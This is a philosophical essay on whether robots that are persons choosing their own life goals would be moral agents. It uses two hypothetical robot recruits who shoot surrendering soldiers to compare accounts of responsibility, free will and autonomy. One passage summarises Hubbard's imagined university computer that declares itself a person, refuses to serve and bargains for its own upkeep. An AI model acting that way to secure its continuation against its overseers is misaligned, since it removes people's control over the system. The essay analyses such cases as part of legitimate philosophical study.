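# Robots built as persons who choose their own life goals: would they be moral agents?

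## The robot who enlists, and the terms needed to judge it

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be responsible for what it does. Western philosophers have traditionally applied the idea only to human beings. Computers and robots have led some people to question that restriction, though much of the resulting literature concerns machines that carry out tasks people set for them. A robot that is a person in the full moral sense and chooses its own life goals raises a different problem. It might become a scientist, refuse all work, or join the army. If it then does something terrible, does it deserve blame as a human would?

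Suppose engineers build Robot A as a person and give it no occupation. It grows up among other people, works in a laboratory for some years, teaches for a while, spends a period doing little, and eventually enlists without anyone asking it to. Robot B left the workshop last week. Its makers designed its character to match A's in everything that bears on a decision: the same values and convictions, the same intelligence, and the same ability to think a wish over and drop it. B also shares A's wish to enlist, which A took years to arrive at and B had from the moment it was switched on. B has no false memories of a youth and knows that it is a week old.

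Some months later, in separate actions, each of them opens fire on enemy soldiers who have thrown down their weapons and raised their hands. Nobody ordered the shooting, nothing malfunctioned, and each robot understood that the soldiers were surrendering.

The two recruits were invented for this discussion. Their victims are surrendering soldiers because killing them is wrong whether or not the war is just, so any disagreement about A and B has to be about the robots. Many people will be readier to blame A than B. But B's makers built it to want to be a soldier, and most soldiers who want to be soldiers never shoot prisoners, so B did not simply do what it was built to do.

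### Persons, agents and patients

In this report, a person is a being with the full moral standing of a normal adult human, whatever it is made of. An artificial person is a person whom somebody deliberately made, from metal or from living cells. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a usual view that being a person is what makes an entity a responsible agent, and that personhood goes with free will and conscious experience. If the definition included all of that, calling A and B persons would already imply that they are responsible agents, so this report defines persons only by their moral standing and leaves the question of their responsibility open.

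In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) draw on the political philosopher John Rawls to explain what might give a robot that standing. Rawls held that two capacities are enough to make someone a full and equal member of society where political justice is concerned: a sense of justice, and a conception of the good, which is roughly an idea of what makes a life worth living. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad, so a machine with no feelings could in principle be a person. Many philosophers who ground moral status in sentience will disagree, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar allow that adding a sentience requirement, or giving up Rawls's account altogether, may be defensible. The example does not depend on who is right, because anyone who thinks that persons must feel can suppose that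 A and B do.

They treat the two capacities as lasting ones, which a person exercises over a whole life, and they doubt that a language model running for a few minutes could be a person even if it had experiences during that time. B has existed for only a week when it enlists, but it will go on existing and has the capacities in a stable form, so its youth alone would not prevent it from being a person.

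A moral patient is a being whom others can wrong and whose interests count for their own sake. An infant is a patient but not an agent, because we can wrong it by dropping it but it does no wrong when it bites. Müller gives simple animals as another example, since they can feel pain but cannot make choices they could justify. Whether anything can be an agent without being a patient is more contentious. Philosophers who work on groups commonly think a corporation can. On the standard view, as Collins describes it in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, a company can deserve blame in its own right because it forms attitudes and acts on them as an agent does, but it has no moral rights of its own because it feels nothing. Collins thinks the best argument that companies can deserve blame casts doubt on the claim that they have no moral rights.

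A being can clearly be a moral patient without being a moral agent, and arguably the reverse is possible too. A and B are moral patients because they are persons, so scrapping either of them to save storage costs would be a grave wrong. Showing that either can do wrong requires a further argument about what they can understand and control.

Calling someone a moral agent is not praise, either, since a murderer is as much a moral agent as a nurse. Some authors use "artificial moral agent" in a thinner sense, taken from software engineering, that raises no questions of rights or responsibility. That sense is of little use for deciding whether to blame a recruit who has shot prisoners.

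### Two meanings of autonomy

A and B differ in kind from the many weapons that newspapers call autonomous. The philosopher Erich Riesen explained why in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 essay defending research on these weapons, published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association.

Military planners divide an engagement into four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. A machine has machine autonomy if it can carry out all four without a human directing each one. The US Navy's Aegis system can do this in one of its modes while a human supervises and keeps the power to stop it. The Israeli Harpy, which circles over a limited area looking for enemy radars, can do it without supervision in one of its settings. Neither has moral autonomy, which in Riesen's words takes "the capability to choose life-guiding principles and goals". Weapons of this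 sort get their goals from the people who make and use them. Riesen concludes that they can malfunction or make mistakes but cannot commit war crimes.

Machine autonomy comes in degrees, and engineers measure it against human control. Müller points out that a system can have a good deal of it without raising any question of responsibility. Conversely, a private who moves only on a sergeant's orders has very little machine autonomy but as much moral autonomy as anybody else. Machines have become more capable, but that alone has not given them moral autonomy. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, writing about the language-model agents of 2026, which can plan and pursue long tasks with little guidance, call them autonomous only in the sense that they select actions and adjust plans without continuous human help.

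A and B have both kinds of autonomy. Moral autonomy, to expand slightly on Riesen's account, is the ability to choose, examine and revise the goals and principles one lives by. B's makers gave it this ability, but B has never applied it to its wish to enlist. Philosophers disagree about whether to blame B, partly because they disagree about whether an unused ability is enough to make the wish B's own.

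### Cause, law and blame

"Responsible" has several senses, and arguments about robots often shift between them. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to the deaths of three. The machine was causally responsible for the overdoses, but nobody blames it. Matthew Talbert gives human examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. A young child can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for blame. An adult who does meet them has a good excuse if they flip a switch and set off an explosion they had no reason to expect.

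Legal responsibility is different again. Williams (2006), in *Responsibility*, notes that people often judge one another's responsibility informally, in moral judgment, and sometimes formally, as courts do. The law can also have purposes other than assigning blame. A legislature could make a manufacturer pay for any harm its robots do, because somebody has to compensate the victims, without deciding that anyone at the company deserves blame. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) likewise treats moral agents and legal agents as separate categories, even though an individual human can uncontroversially be both.

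Moral responsibility here means being a fit target of blame or praise for an act, not having an obligation, as in a "moral responsibility" to help a neighbour or an ally. Riesen, answering a reader's comment on the essay, separates the three in much the same way. He adds that moral culpability always falls on individual persons, never on a company in its own right, and that fining a corporation makes sense only because it consists of people who can suffer the loss. A and B are assumed to be individual persons, so this restriction does not exclude them.

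Each robot pulled its own trigger, so each is causally responsible for its shooting. Their legal responsibility depends on the relevant law, which could treat the two alike or differently for reasons of policy. The remaining question is whether each robot deserves blame.

*Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share, at a minimum. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it. They must know, and be able to consider, the possible consequences of the action. They must also choose freely, which rules out acts completely determined by outside forces. A and B both meet the first two conditions. They knew what bullets do and what surrender means. An objector will dispute the third, more easily for B than for A, because B's makers are an identifiable outside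 force whose design for B is documented. If the objection succeeds, and the makers and officers also have good excuses, the deaths leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems that somebody should answer but nobody can fairly be held responsible. Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument about autonomous weapons made this result famous.

### Free will, as far as the robots need it

The condition of free choice raises an old dispute about free will. According to *Free Will* (Levy, 2024), philosophers typically understand free will as the kind and degree of control an agent needs over its actions to deserve blame or praise for them. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives two reasons to think that determinism would rule out free will. If only one future is possible,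 nobody could have done otherwise. And if the conditions that guarantee an action were in place before the agent existed, the agent is not the action's ultimate source. Incompatibilists accept at least one of these arguments. Some of them, the libertarians, hold that people are free and that determinism is therefore false. Others, the sceptics, hold that nobody ever deserves blame, and many present-day sceptics add that chance events in the brain would not change this. Compatibilists hold that an agent can be free and responsible even if its choices are determined. Some argue that the ability to do otherwise, properly understood, is compatible with determinism; others argue that responsibility never required that ability. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) cites a survey in which almost 60% of the professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists.

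Running on a deterministic program does not by itself make a robot less responsible than a human in a deterministic world. If determinism rules out responsibility, then in such a world A, B and the human soldiers in their regiment all lack it. List argues that a mechanical make-up does not rule out free will either, since human beings consist of cells that choose nothing. On his account, a system has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those beliefs and desires. He considers free will necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Great apes plausibly have free will in his sense but largely lack the capacity for moral thought. The hypothesis gives A and B both free will and the capacity for moral thought.

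The worry about sources fits B most closely. In the usual version, the conditions behind a person's choices are impersonal, such as physics, genes, weather and the accidents of a childhood. But B's enlistment traces back to a group of people who wanted a recruit and specified one. Engineers also settled A's starting temperament, perhaps its curiosity or its tolerance for discomfort, and this must have influenced which lives it tried and which it gave up. Unlike B's makers, though, they left the goal open.

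### What the hypothesis grants

The example assumes that both robots are persons and that both can choose their goals. An opponent cannot answer that A and B are just elaborate machines without moral standing, because that changes the example.

The opponent can still ask whether such a being is possible. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that any present AI system has the two capacities Rawls described, and they do not expect future systems to acquire them unless developers deliberately choose architectures and training for that purpose. They also think the technical demands may be fairly modest, at about the level of an ordinary human and nowhere near superintelligence, and that developers may soon be able to meet them. This forecast about engineering could be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

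Even if a robot could be responsible for its actions, having been made by others might remove that responsibility. Theories of responsibility disagree about this, as A and B show. On a structural account, only an agent's present make-up matters, so A and B deserve the same blame because their make-up is the same in every relevant respect. A history-sensitive account also considers how an agent came by its values, and it may blame A but excuse B. It could also blame both, on the grounds that B had served for months with the power to reconsider and never tried to use it, which had made the wish B's own by the time of the shooting.

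The two questions are connected. According to the encyclopedia's survey of computing and responsibility, the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that a robot's capacities result from engineering and programming, and that this undermines its autonomy and disqualifies it as a moral agent. If they are right, A is in no better position than B. Its years in the laboratory and the classroom would make no difference, and no engineer could build a robot free to choose its own life.

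## What makes any being a moral agent

Hakli and Mäkelä object to where a robot's capacities come from, but their objection doesn't settle which capacities a moral agent needs. Philosophers who write about machines disagree widely about this. Rescue dogs and some software qualify as moral agents under the least demanding accounts, but the most demanding ones rule out anything without feelings, however well it reasons.

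A thermostat, a dog and a chess program are useful test cases for comparing accounts of moral agency. Nobody blames a thermostat for a cold night. People scold dogs, but few think a dog is wicked for stealing food. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but the game has no bearing on anyone's welfare. An account that implies any of these deserves blame is probably flawed.

### Agents without minds

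Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, aim to describe moral agency without mentioning minds. They first give three criteria for being an agent of any kind. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it changes its state in response to a stimulus; autonomous, meaning that it can also change its state without one; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules that govern these changes.

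Whether something meets the criteria for moral agency depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to record. For example, a quartermaster may describe a soldier by boot size and rations, while a medic describes the same soldier by pulse and blood group. Both descriptions are accurate, but they support different conclusions about what the soldier can do.

Whether something counts as an agent depends on the level at which it is observed, as a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961 shows. It learned noughts and crosses with about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it could face, and the beads in each box stood for the possible moves. The operator picked each move by drawing a bead at random. After a loss, the operator removed the bead used for each move. After a draw, the operator doubled those beads instead, and after a win quadrupled them.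 In time the machine stopped losing. Someone who watches a single game sees no adaptation. Over a long tournament, an observer sees the machine change the way it plays and can count it as an agent. But anyone who looks inside the boxes finds one fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, and no longer sees the machine as adapting.

Floridi and Sanders hold that an agent is a moral agent if it can act for good or evil. It is good if all its actions respect a threshold defined on the observed features, and evil if any action violates it. An ordinary thermostat does not qualify, because it only reacts. A hospital thermostat that tracked patients' health and revised its own settings from experience would qualify, and it would be evil in this sense if it let the patients get too cold. Dogs clearly qualify. A chess program that learns is an agent to anyone who cannot read its code, though it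 is hard to see what good or evil it could do by playing chess.

Calling the thermostat evil is less absurd than it sounds, because Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. For them, an agent is accountable for a good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome, but responsible only if it has the right intentional states. The hospital would repair the thermostat and blame nobody, or blame the manufacturer. It can be useful to hold an agent accountable without holding it responsible. Parents, for example, correct small children long before they think them blameworthy. But Floridi and Sanders use "moral agent" to mean a source of good or harm, and the thermostat is not a moral agent in the sense used here.

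*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply, uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between humans and computers. It also raises the question of whether an agent that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. Designers see the code, so at their level the machine may seem to follow fixed rules rather than adapt. That alone cannot disqualify it as a moral agent, because a neuroscientist with a complete record of a person's brain might find fixed rules there too.

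### Robots judged by how they behave

Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on this approach but requires more. He holds that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person if it meets three conditions. First, it must be significantly autonomous, meaning that no other agent directly controls it. Second, its behaviour must be intentional, or at least so complex that observers have to ascribe to it some inclination to do good or harm. Third, it must be in a position of responsibility, so that we can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming it believes it has a duty to somebody, even if that belief is merely apparent. Sullins gives the example of a robot nurse whose behaviour we could explain only by supposing that it thinks it must look after its patients.

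A thermostat runs unsupervised, but nobody needs to ascribe intentions to it. People say that a chess program wants the queen, and they may find its moves hard to predict without assuming this, but the program has no apparent wish to help or hurt anyone and nobody is in its care. A guide dog comes much closer to being a moral agent. Sullins thinks a good guide dog is praiseworthy in itself, and he mentions the more contentious view that dogs have moral rights and possibly some limited responsibilities.

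The test is easy to apply because it requires only appearances, but that also makes it easy to fool. A manufacturer that wanted hospitals to blame a robot nurse for its mistakes would only have to make the robot seem devoted.

Sullins also answers Selmer Bringsjord, who argues that robots can never be moral agents because they can do only what their programs make them do. Bringsjord's laboratory used a robot called PERI that could either hold a globe, representing good, or drop it, representing evil. PERI's program determined which it did, and adding a random element would have made the outcome less predictable without making it PERI's choice. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry program human beings too, so if Bringsjord is right, we are not moral agents either. This is a good reply to the claim that a choice doesn't count if it has causes. But PERI has a simpler defect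 in that it doesn't know what dropping the globe represents.

### Resentment, gratitude and robots that keep the rules

P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" gave philosophers a different approach to responsibility, one that starts from how people actually hold one another responsible. People resent injuries, feel grateful for kindnesses and expect a certain regard from each other. On this approach, a responsible agent is someone toward whom such responses are fitting.

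Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, uses Strawson's method but reaches a result that many of Strawson's followers would reject. Nobody can observe another person's reasons directly, so blame and praise work on behaviour, by making wrongdoing unpleasant and doing right pleasant. Gogoshin's example is a man who promised to help a friend move house but stayed in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. He already knew that promises bind, but his friend's resentment gives him a further motive to keep the next one. Gogoshin concludes that these practices require people to have the capacity to conform to moral rules. On this view, a robot that could do so reliably would be a responsible agent and a member of the moral community.

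Readers who dislike this conclusion can add sentience as a condition of membership. But Gogoshin warns that if they raise the standard of responsibility itself, they will probably have to exclude many humans they now include.

A thermostat and a chess program follow rules, but not the moral rules of any society. A dog is sensitive to approval and can learn not to bite, but it cannot follow most of what adults expect of one another, so it is at best a very junior member of a society.

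We can care about more than behaviour even though, as Gogoshin rightly says, we cannot see into one another's heads. A pedestrian soaked by a passing car will resent the driver if she thinks he steered for the puddle, perhaps on poor evidence. She will stop resenting him if she learns that his brakes failed, although the damage to her coat is the same. Resentment seems to be a response to what someone's conduct shows about their regard for others. If so, it is out of place towards a robot that is incapable of such regard, even if the robot has never broken a rule.

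Daniel Tigard, as Gogoshin summarises him, takes a middle position. He separates responsibility for one's character, for one's regard for others and for one's judgments. On this view, an artificial agent might have to answer for a bad judgment even though it would not be appropriate to resent the agent.

### Free choice and the intention to act

Most traditional philosophical accounts require more of a moral agent than good conduct. On what Brey (2014) calls the standard conception, moral agents can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, are expected by others to keep to moral standards, and are responsible for what they do. Brey finds that only rational adult human beings fit this description.

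Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, reduces the requirements to free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. To choose freely, one must at least be the direct cause of one's behaviour. Someone injected with a drug that makes them helplessly angry does not choose what the anger makes them do. Knowing right from wrong requires grasping concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", accepting or at least understanding some basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma counts dogs as agents because they do things intentionally, but not as moral agents, because they cannot deliberate about reasons. Trees do not act at all when they grow leaves, and presumably thermostats do not act either.

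Neither requirement mentions consciousness, but Himma thinks both presuppose it. On this view, praise and censure are rational only toward beings that can experience states like pride and shame. That is a good reason not to reproach an unfeeling machine, but a weaker reason to deny that it did wrong, since people blame tyrants who died centuries ago without hoping to shame them. Himma could reply that the tyrants were capable of shame when they acted. That is true, but then the capacity must matter for some reason other than making reproach useful.

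Johnson, in *Computer systems*, finds a different shortfall. On the traditional account that she uses, behaviour is action only if five conditions hold:

1. There is an agent with internal mental states, including an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The internal states cause the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect helps or harms a moral patient.

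A computer that switches off a life-support machine plausibly meets the last four conditions. Johnson argues that it has no mental states and that, even if we called its internal states mental, it would still lack an intending to act. She explains this intending with two men, John and Jack, who both believe that a woman called Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want her to stop, and have a gun at hand. Although their beliefs and desires are the same, only John forms the intention and shoots. Johnson attributes the difference to their freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious.

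Machines still matter morally on this view. Unlike a falling rock, a landmine that kills a child years after a war is not morally neutral, because its designers made it to explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to put it. Johnson applies the same reasoning to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns better methods as it goes. The program learns as somebody programmed it to. If its designer and user cannot foresee what it will do, they are engaged in risky behaviour. She concludes that computers are "moral entities" but can never be moral agents by themselves.

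This seems right for landmines and chess programs, but the word "never" is harder to defend. Johnson allows that some computers may be non-deterministic, but objects that we cannot know whether they are free in the way humans are. If we cannot know, we should suspend judgment about future machines.

### Acting for a moral reason

Many philosophers now put more weight on reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to grasp moral reasons and act on them, than on a mysterious freedom. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, divides this capacity into three abilities. An agent must notice what is morally relevant in a situation, treat it as counting for or against an action, and control its decisions accordingly, so that it would have decided differently if the reasons had been different. Semler's character Aleks can walk home by a short route on which he would injure a bystander, or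 by a longer one on which nobody gets hurt. Aleks must notice the injury, count it against the short route, and be able to change his path because of it.

A thermostat has none of these abilities. A dog may notice that someone is in distress, but it cannot weigh the distress against a promise. Véliz (2021) remarks in *Moral zombies* that if a chess program had moral objections to its work and could act on them, it could at least shut itself off in protest. Her grimmer example is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States by searching the poorest postcodes for people who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. The software cannot consider whether it is right to prey on them.

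Véliz thinks that greater intelligence would not cure this defect, because the missing ingredient is sentience. A zombie, in the philosophy of mind, is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise just as we do, and would never feel remorse. Véliz's argument that it would not be a moral agent runs roughly as follows:

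1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel can value things.
4. So a being that cannot feel is not a moral agent, whatever it does.

In support of the third premise, Véliz describes how people's own experience guides them. We imagine what an action would do to somebody, remember what pain is like, and flinch. If someone asks a moral zombie to stop standing on their foot because it hurts, the zombie will move, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to that reason. She thinks agents need some acquaintance with pain, but not with every kind. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

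Semler rejects the third premise. On a popular philosophical account, a desire is a state that works with beliefs to produce action, and it need not involve feeling. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling anything about it. A being without feelings could want other people to be well off in the same way. Moral understanding also doesn't depend on knowing how things feel to the victim. We understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, and why, even though we have no idea what its suffering is like. If a zombie had injured someone, could explain why this was wrong and offered to compensate the victim, Semler sees no clear reason to excuse it.

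However, everyone who worries about octopuses has felt some pain, and Véliz requires only that. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that such a being could exist is partly speculative.

Véliz and Semler both discuss psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but lack moral emotions. Véliz thinks this lack makes them unable to appreciate morality. Semler suggests that they may understand it perfectly well and be bad moral agents, or that their failures may come from poor rational self-control. Psychopaths also pose a problem for Véliz because they feel pleasure and pain. If they are not moral agents, then sentience is not sufficient for moral agency, and what they lack is something narrower, such as sympathy.

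Semler has the stronger position on what is conceivable. Véliz shows that feeling guides human beings towards moral reasons, but this does not rule out beings that are guided by something else. Whether anyone could build such a being is a separate question. Semler acknowledges that the conclusion would also conflict with theories of responsibility that treat emotions as central.

### From moral standing to moral agency

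Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, offer a way to argue about artificial beings without first settling which capacities matter. Their argument is about moral status:

1. If one entity deserves some degree of moral consideration and another does not, there must be a relevant difference between them that grounds this.
2. Some possible AIs do not differ from human beings in any such respect.
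3. So some possible AIs deserve moral consideration similar to that of human beings.

They think that denying the first premise would make ethics implausibly arbitrary, and they focus on the second. In their view, only psychological and social properties are directly relevant, so being made of silicon matters only if it affects these. They also argue from gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace a small part of someone's brain with an artificial part that contributes identically to the person's psychology and leaves their relationships unchanged. The person keeps their rights. If the surgeons could continue until nothing natural remained, the result would be an artificial being with the same rights.

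The first premise is just as plausible for blame. Anyone who blames a human soldier for shooting prisoners but excuses a robot for doing the same must identify a relevant difference between them. But blame depends on different properties. An AI that matched humans only in its capacity for suffering would, like an infant, be a moral patient but not a moral agent. To be an agent, it would have to match adults in understanding and control. Schwitzgebel and Garza stipulate that their AIs have human-like practical reasoning as well as human-like joy and suffering, so these AIs would presumably meet that condition.

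A being's history is a harder problem. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that design history does not matter to moral status once we know a being's psychological and social properties, and few people would say that someone has fewer rights because of how they came to want what they want. On a history-sensitive account, though, that history can affect what they deserve blame for. Suppose surgeons replace a sergeant's brain piece by piece until she is wholly artificial. She could still be answerable for her orders, but she would have had a childhood and a career. In this respect she resembles A, so her case does not show that B is answerable too. Applied to agency, the argument shows that being a machine is not in itself an excuse, but it leaves open any excuse that would also cover a human being with the same history.

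### Limits on computation

An opponent may answer that robots differ from us in a relevant way because they compute, and some things cannot be done by computation. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider three such claims: that artificial beings must lack free will (inspired by Ada Lovelace), consciousness (inspired by John Searle) or insight (inspired by Roger Penrose). All three thinkers were more cautious than the claims they inspired. Lovelace was writing in 1843 about Charles Babbage's analytical engine. Searle saw no reason in principle why a machine could not understand English or Chinese. Penrose believes that human consciousness can go beyond algorithms, but he suggests that we might one day discover what makes this possible and create it artificially.

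Computation has proven limits. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. A similar proof applies to conduct. Suppose engineers had a checker that could correctly report, for any program, whether it would ever fire on prisoners. Someone could then write a program, Q, that runs the checker on Q itself. If the checker predicts that Q will never fire, Q fires. If it predicts that Q will fire, Q shuts down without firing. Either way the prediction is false, so no such checker can exist.

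The proof applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real robot has a finite number of internal states, though far too many for anyone to check. The proof still gives reason to doubt that there is a general method of certifying software as moral. It does not rule out that a particular robot could recognise that the soldiers in front of it have surrendered and lower its rifle.

Humans have no such general method either. If an officer followed a definite procedure to predict what every possible program would do, the procedure would fail on some program, just as the checker fails on Q. Officers cannot certify every recruit in advance, but nobody concludes from this that officers or recruits are not moral agents.

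Penrose argues that humans are not subject to the limits. He relies on Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. Penrose thinks that human mathematicians can see the truth of statements that the rules cannot prove. A common reply is that they can do this only if they know the rules are consistent, and that if their own thought follows rules, they have no infallible way of knowing that those rules are consistent.

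Even if Penrose is right, the objection to robots fails. If human brains can do only what a computer could do, we are moral agents despite having a computer's limits. If brains depend on a physical process that no computer can imitate, engineers might one day put the same process into a robot. Schwitzgebel and Garza mention artificially grown biological systems and systems that exploit quantum effects. They argue similarly that a god who gives immaterial souls to human beings might give one to the right sort of machine.

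An opponent could limit the objection to robots that run on conventional computers, but would then have to show that moral understanding needs the special process. Recognising that one should not shoot a prisoner does not seem to require insight into unprovable statements of arithmetic.

### Present AI systems

Today's language-model agents meet the less demanding standards fairly well. They respond to messages, keep working between instructions and adjust their methods to what has happened, at least to an observer who sees their conduct but not the stored text and fixed parameters behind it. At that level of observation, they are agents as Floridi and Sanders define the term, and one that handles medical appointments can do good or harm. Whether they follow moral rules reliably enough to belong to Gogoshin's moral community is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between systems.

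Existing systems do less well by the standard of moral understanding. Semler grants that some of them use concepts, including moral ones, accurately and appropriately, but does not accept that they therefore possess those concepts. Possession may require a more systematic ability. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary, and someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule from a mere convention. Semler rules out simple chatbots as moral agents and thinks artificial moral agents are a long way off. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's 2026 doubts about present systems also suggest a lack of moral understanding, since a being without a sense of justice would have trouble responding to moral reasons.

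Véliz wrote in 2021 that we can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons. That is true of a chess program, but a language model in 2026 will often change its plan when a user points out that the plan would hurt somebody. The dispute is now about whether the model treats the harm as a reason or merely continues the conversation in the way its training favours. Experimenters can get some evidence by changing only the morally relevant facts and seeing whether the decision changes. This test would not satisfy Véliz, who would still want to know whether the system feels anything. She also warns that if we wrongly treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and deploy them will escape blame.

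Behdadi and Munthe think the debate is conceptually confused and stuck between the standard conception, which defines moral agency by human-like capacities, and the functionalist one, which defines it by the functions an agent performs. They would rather ask how far to include artificial entities in practices that normally assume moral agency. A hospital deciding what to delegate to software may find this question more useful, but it is less useful after a massacre, because anyone deciding whether to blame a robot will want to know whether the robot deserves it.

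### What being a person gives the two recruits

On Floridi and Sanders's account, A and B are both moral agents, and both count as evil under any sensible threshold, but that doesn't settle whether we should blame them. Sullins's questions are easy to answer, because each robot acted deliberately, without anyone controlling it, in a job that carries duties towards prisoners. Both were also able to keep the rule against killing prisoners, which is the ability Gogoshin requires, and B had kept it for months.

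Some demanding accounts of moral agency require more than personhood. A and B could be persons in the sense that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take from Rawls and still have no feelings, in which case Himma and Véliz would deny that either is a moral agent. Semler would still count both as moral agents, because they can recognise, understand and act on moral reasons. If both robots feel pain and sympathy, Himma and Véliz's objection no longer applies to either, and resentment towards them is easier to defend, since they then have a regard for others that they failed to show.

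Johnson's account is the hardest to apply because she wrote about devices that people design and then use for their own purposes. Nobody was using A for anything when it enlisted. B's makers did want a soldier, but B, like A, formed its own intention to shoot prisoners.

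## What it is to choose one's own goals

A and B each decided to shoot, but only A had lived in other ways before it decided to become a soldier. Whether B also chose its career depends on what choosing a goal involves. Sparrow (2007) gives a short answer in *Killer Robots*, while discussing who should be held responsible for an atrocity committed by an autonomous weapon. On his account, an autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its ends. A fully autonomous agent has also, in some sense, chosen those ends by reasoning from its own experience. Sparrow contrasts this with an agent whose actions are determined by its own nature or by somebody else's ends.

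A fits the definition well. It had worked in a laboratory and a school, knew what it liked and disliked about each, and used that knowledge to decide on the army. B had a week of experience when it enlisted, and its wish to enlist did not come from that experience. On a strict reading, then, B is not fully autonomous, at least for this goal.

A strict reading would exclude many people too. Someone from a military family who never considered another career has plenty of experience but may never have reasoned from it. And hardly anyone comes to like company or dislike pain by reasoning. The words "in some sense" leave room for such cases, but Sparrow doesn't say how much. He doesn't attempt a full account of autonomy, which he says would have to answer questions about the will that have puzzled philosophers for centuries.

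### A plan for one's life

The law might be able to manage with less. Hubbard, in *Do Androids Dream?*, imagines a university's computer system announcing that it is a person and refuses to be a slave. It offers the university 70% of its computing capacity in exchange for power and upkeep. Hubbard, a law professor, thinks the law should let such a machine own itself, unless there is a very good reason not to, if its behaviour shows three capacities:

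1. It can interact with its surroundings, and think and communicate in complex ways.
2. It is aware of itself as a distinct self, and it has a plan of life and a concern for carrying it out.
3. It can live in a community with other persons, on the basis of mutual self-interest at least.

The word "concern" in the second condition excludes many machines. A thermostat has a goal, in that it works towards a certain temperature, but it doesn't care whether the room reaches it. Hubbard thinks that to care about a life plan, a machine must at least care about its own survival and feel that its life has some purpose beyond surviving.

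That purpose can be very modest. Hubbard borrows Rawls's example of a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems and whose pleasure is counting the blades of grass in geometrically shaped lawns. A sensible plan of life for him will centre on counting grass. Hubbard would accept a machine with the same enthusiasm, and would not require it to feel despair when rain kept it from counting.

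B passes this test easily. It wants a military career, knows how to pursue one and would mind losing it. But a robot built to count grass and to be incapable of wanting anything else might well pass too. Hubbard expects a life plan to show some imagination, though no more than ordinary people show, and the test does not require that the planner could have chosen a different plan. The test distinguishes a being with its own goals from a thermostat, and a court would need that distinction to decide whether somebody may own the machine. Hubbard limits the test to the question of ownership and says that moral personhood raises different and in some ways stricter questions.

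### Where the first standard comes from

Anyone who chooses a goal needs some standard to choose it by. When A compared the laboratory with the barracks, it must have relied on preferences it already had, perhaps for being useful or for working outdoors. A might have chosen some of those preferences too, but only by relying on others. A did not choose its first preferences, because it had no earlier ones to choose them by.

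Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, uses this regress to argue that nobody is ever truly responsible for anything. (He is the son of P. F. Strawson, who wrote about resentment.) Slightly shortened, the argument runs:

1. When people act for a reason, what they do depends on how they are, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for how they are, at least in certain mental respects.
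3. To be truly responsible for that, they must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. They could not have made such a choice without already having some principles of choice, P1, such as values, preferences or ideals.
5. To be truly responsible for the result, they must also be truly responsible for having P1, so they must have chosen P1.
6. To choose P1 they needed earlier principles, P2, and so on without end.
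7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

Strawson allows that people can change themselves, but how they try to change and how far they succeed depend on what heredity and experience have already made of them. And if a random event in somebody's brain tips a decision, they are no more responsible for that event than for their genes. Strawson raises this objection against the libertarian Robert Kane, who thinks we form our own characters through efforts of will that nothing fully determines, for instance when we are torn between duty and desire. Strawson asks why someone whose effort happens to turn out well is not merely lucky.

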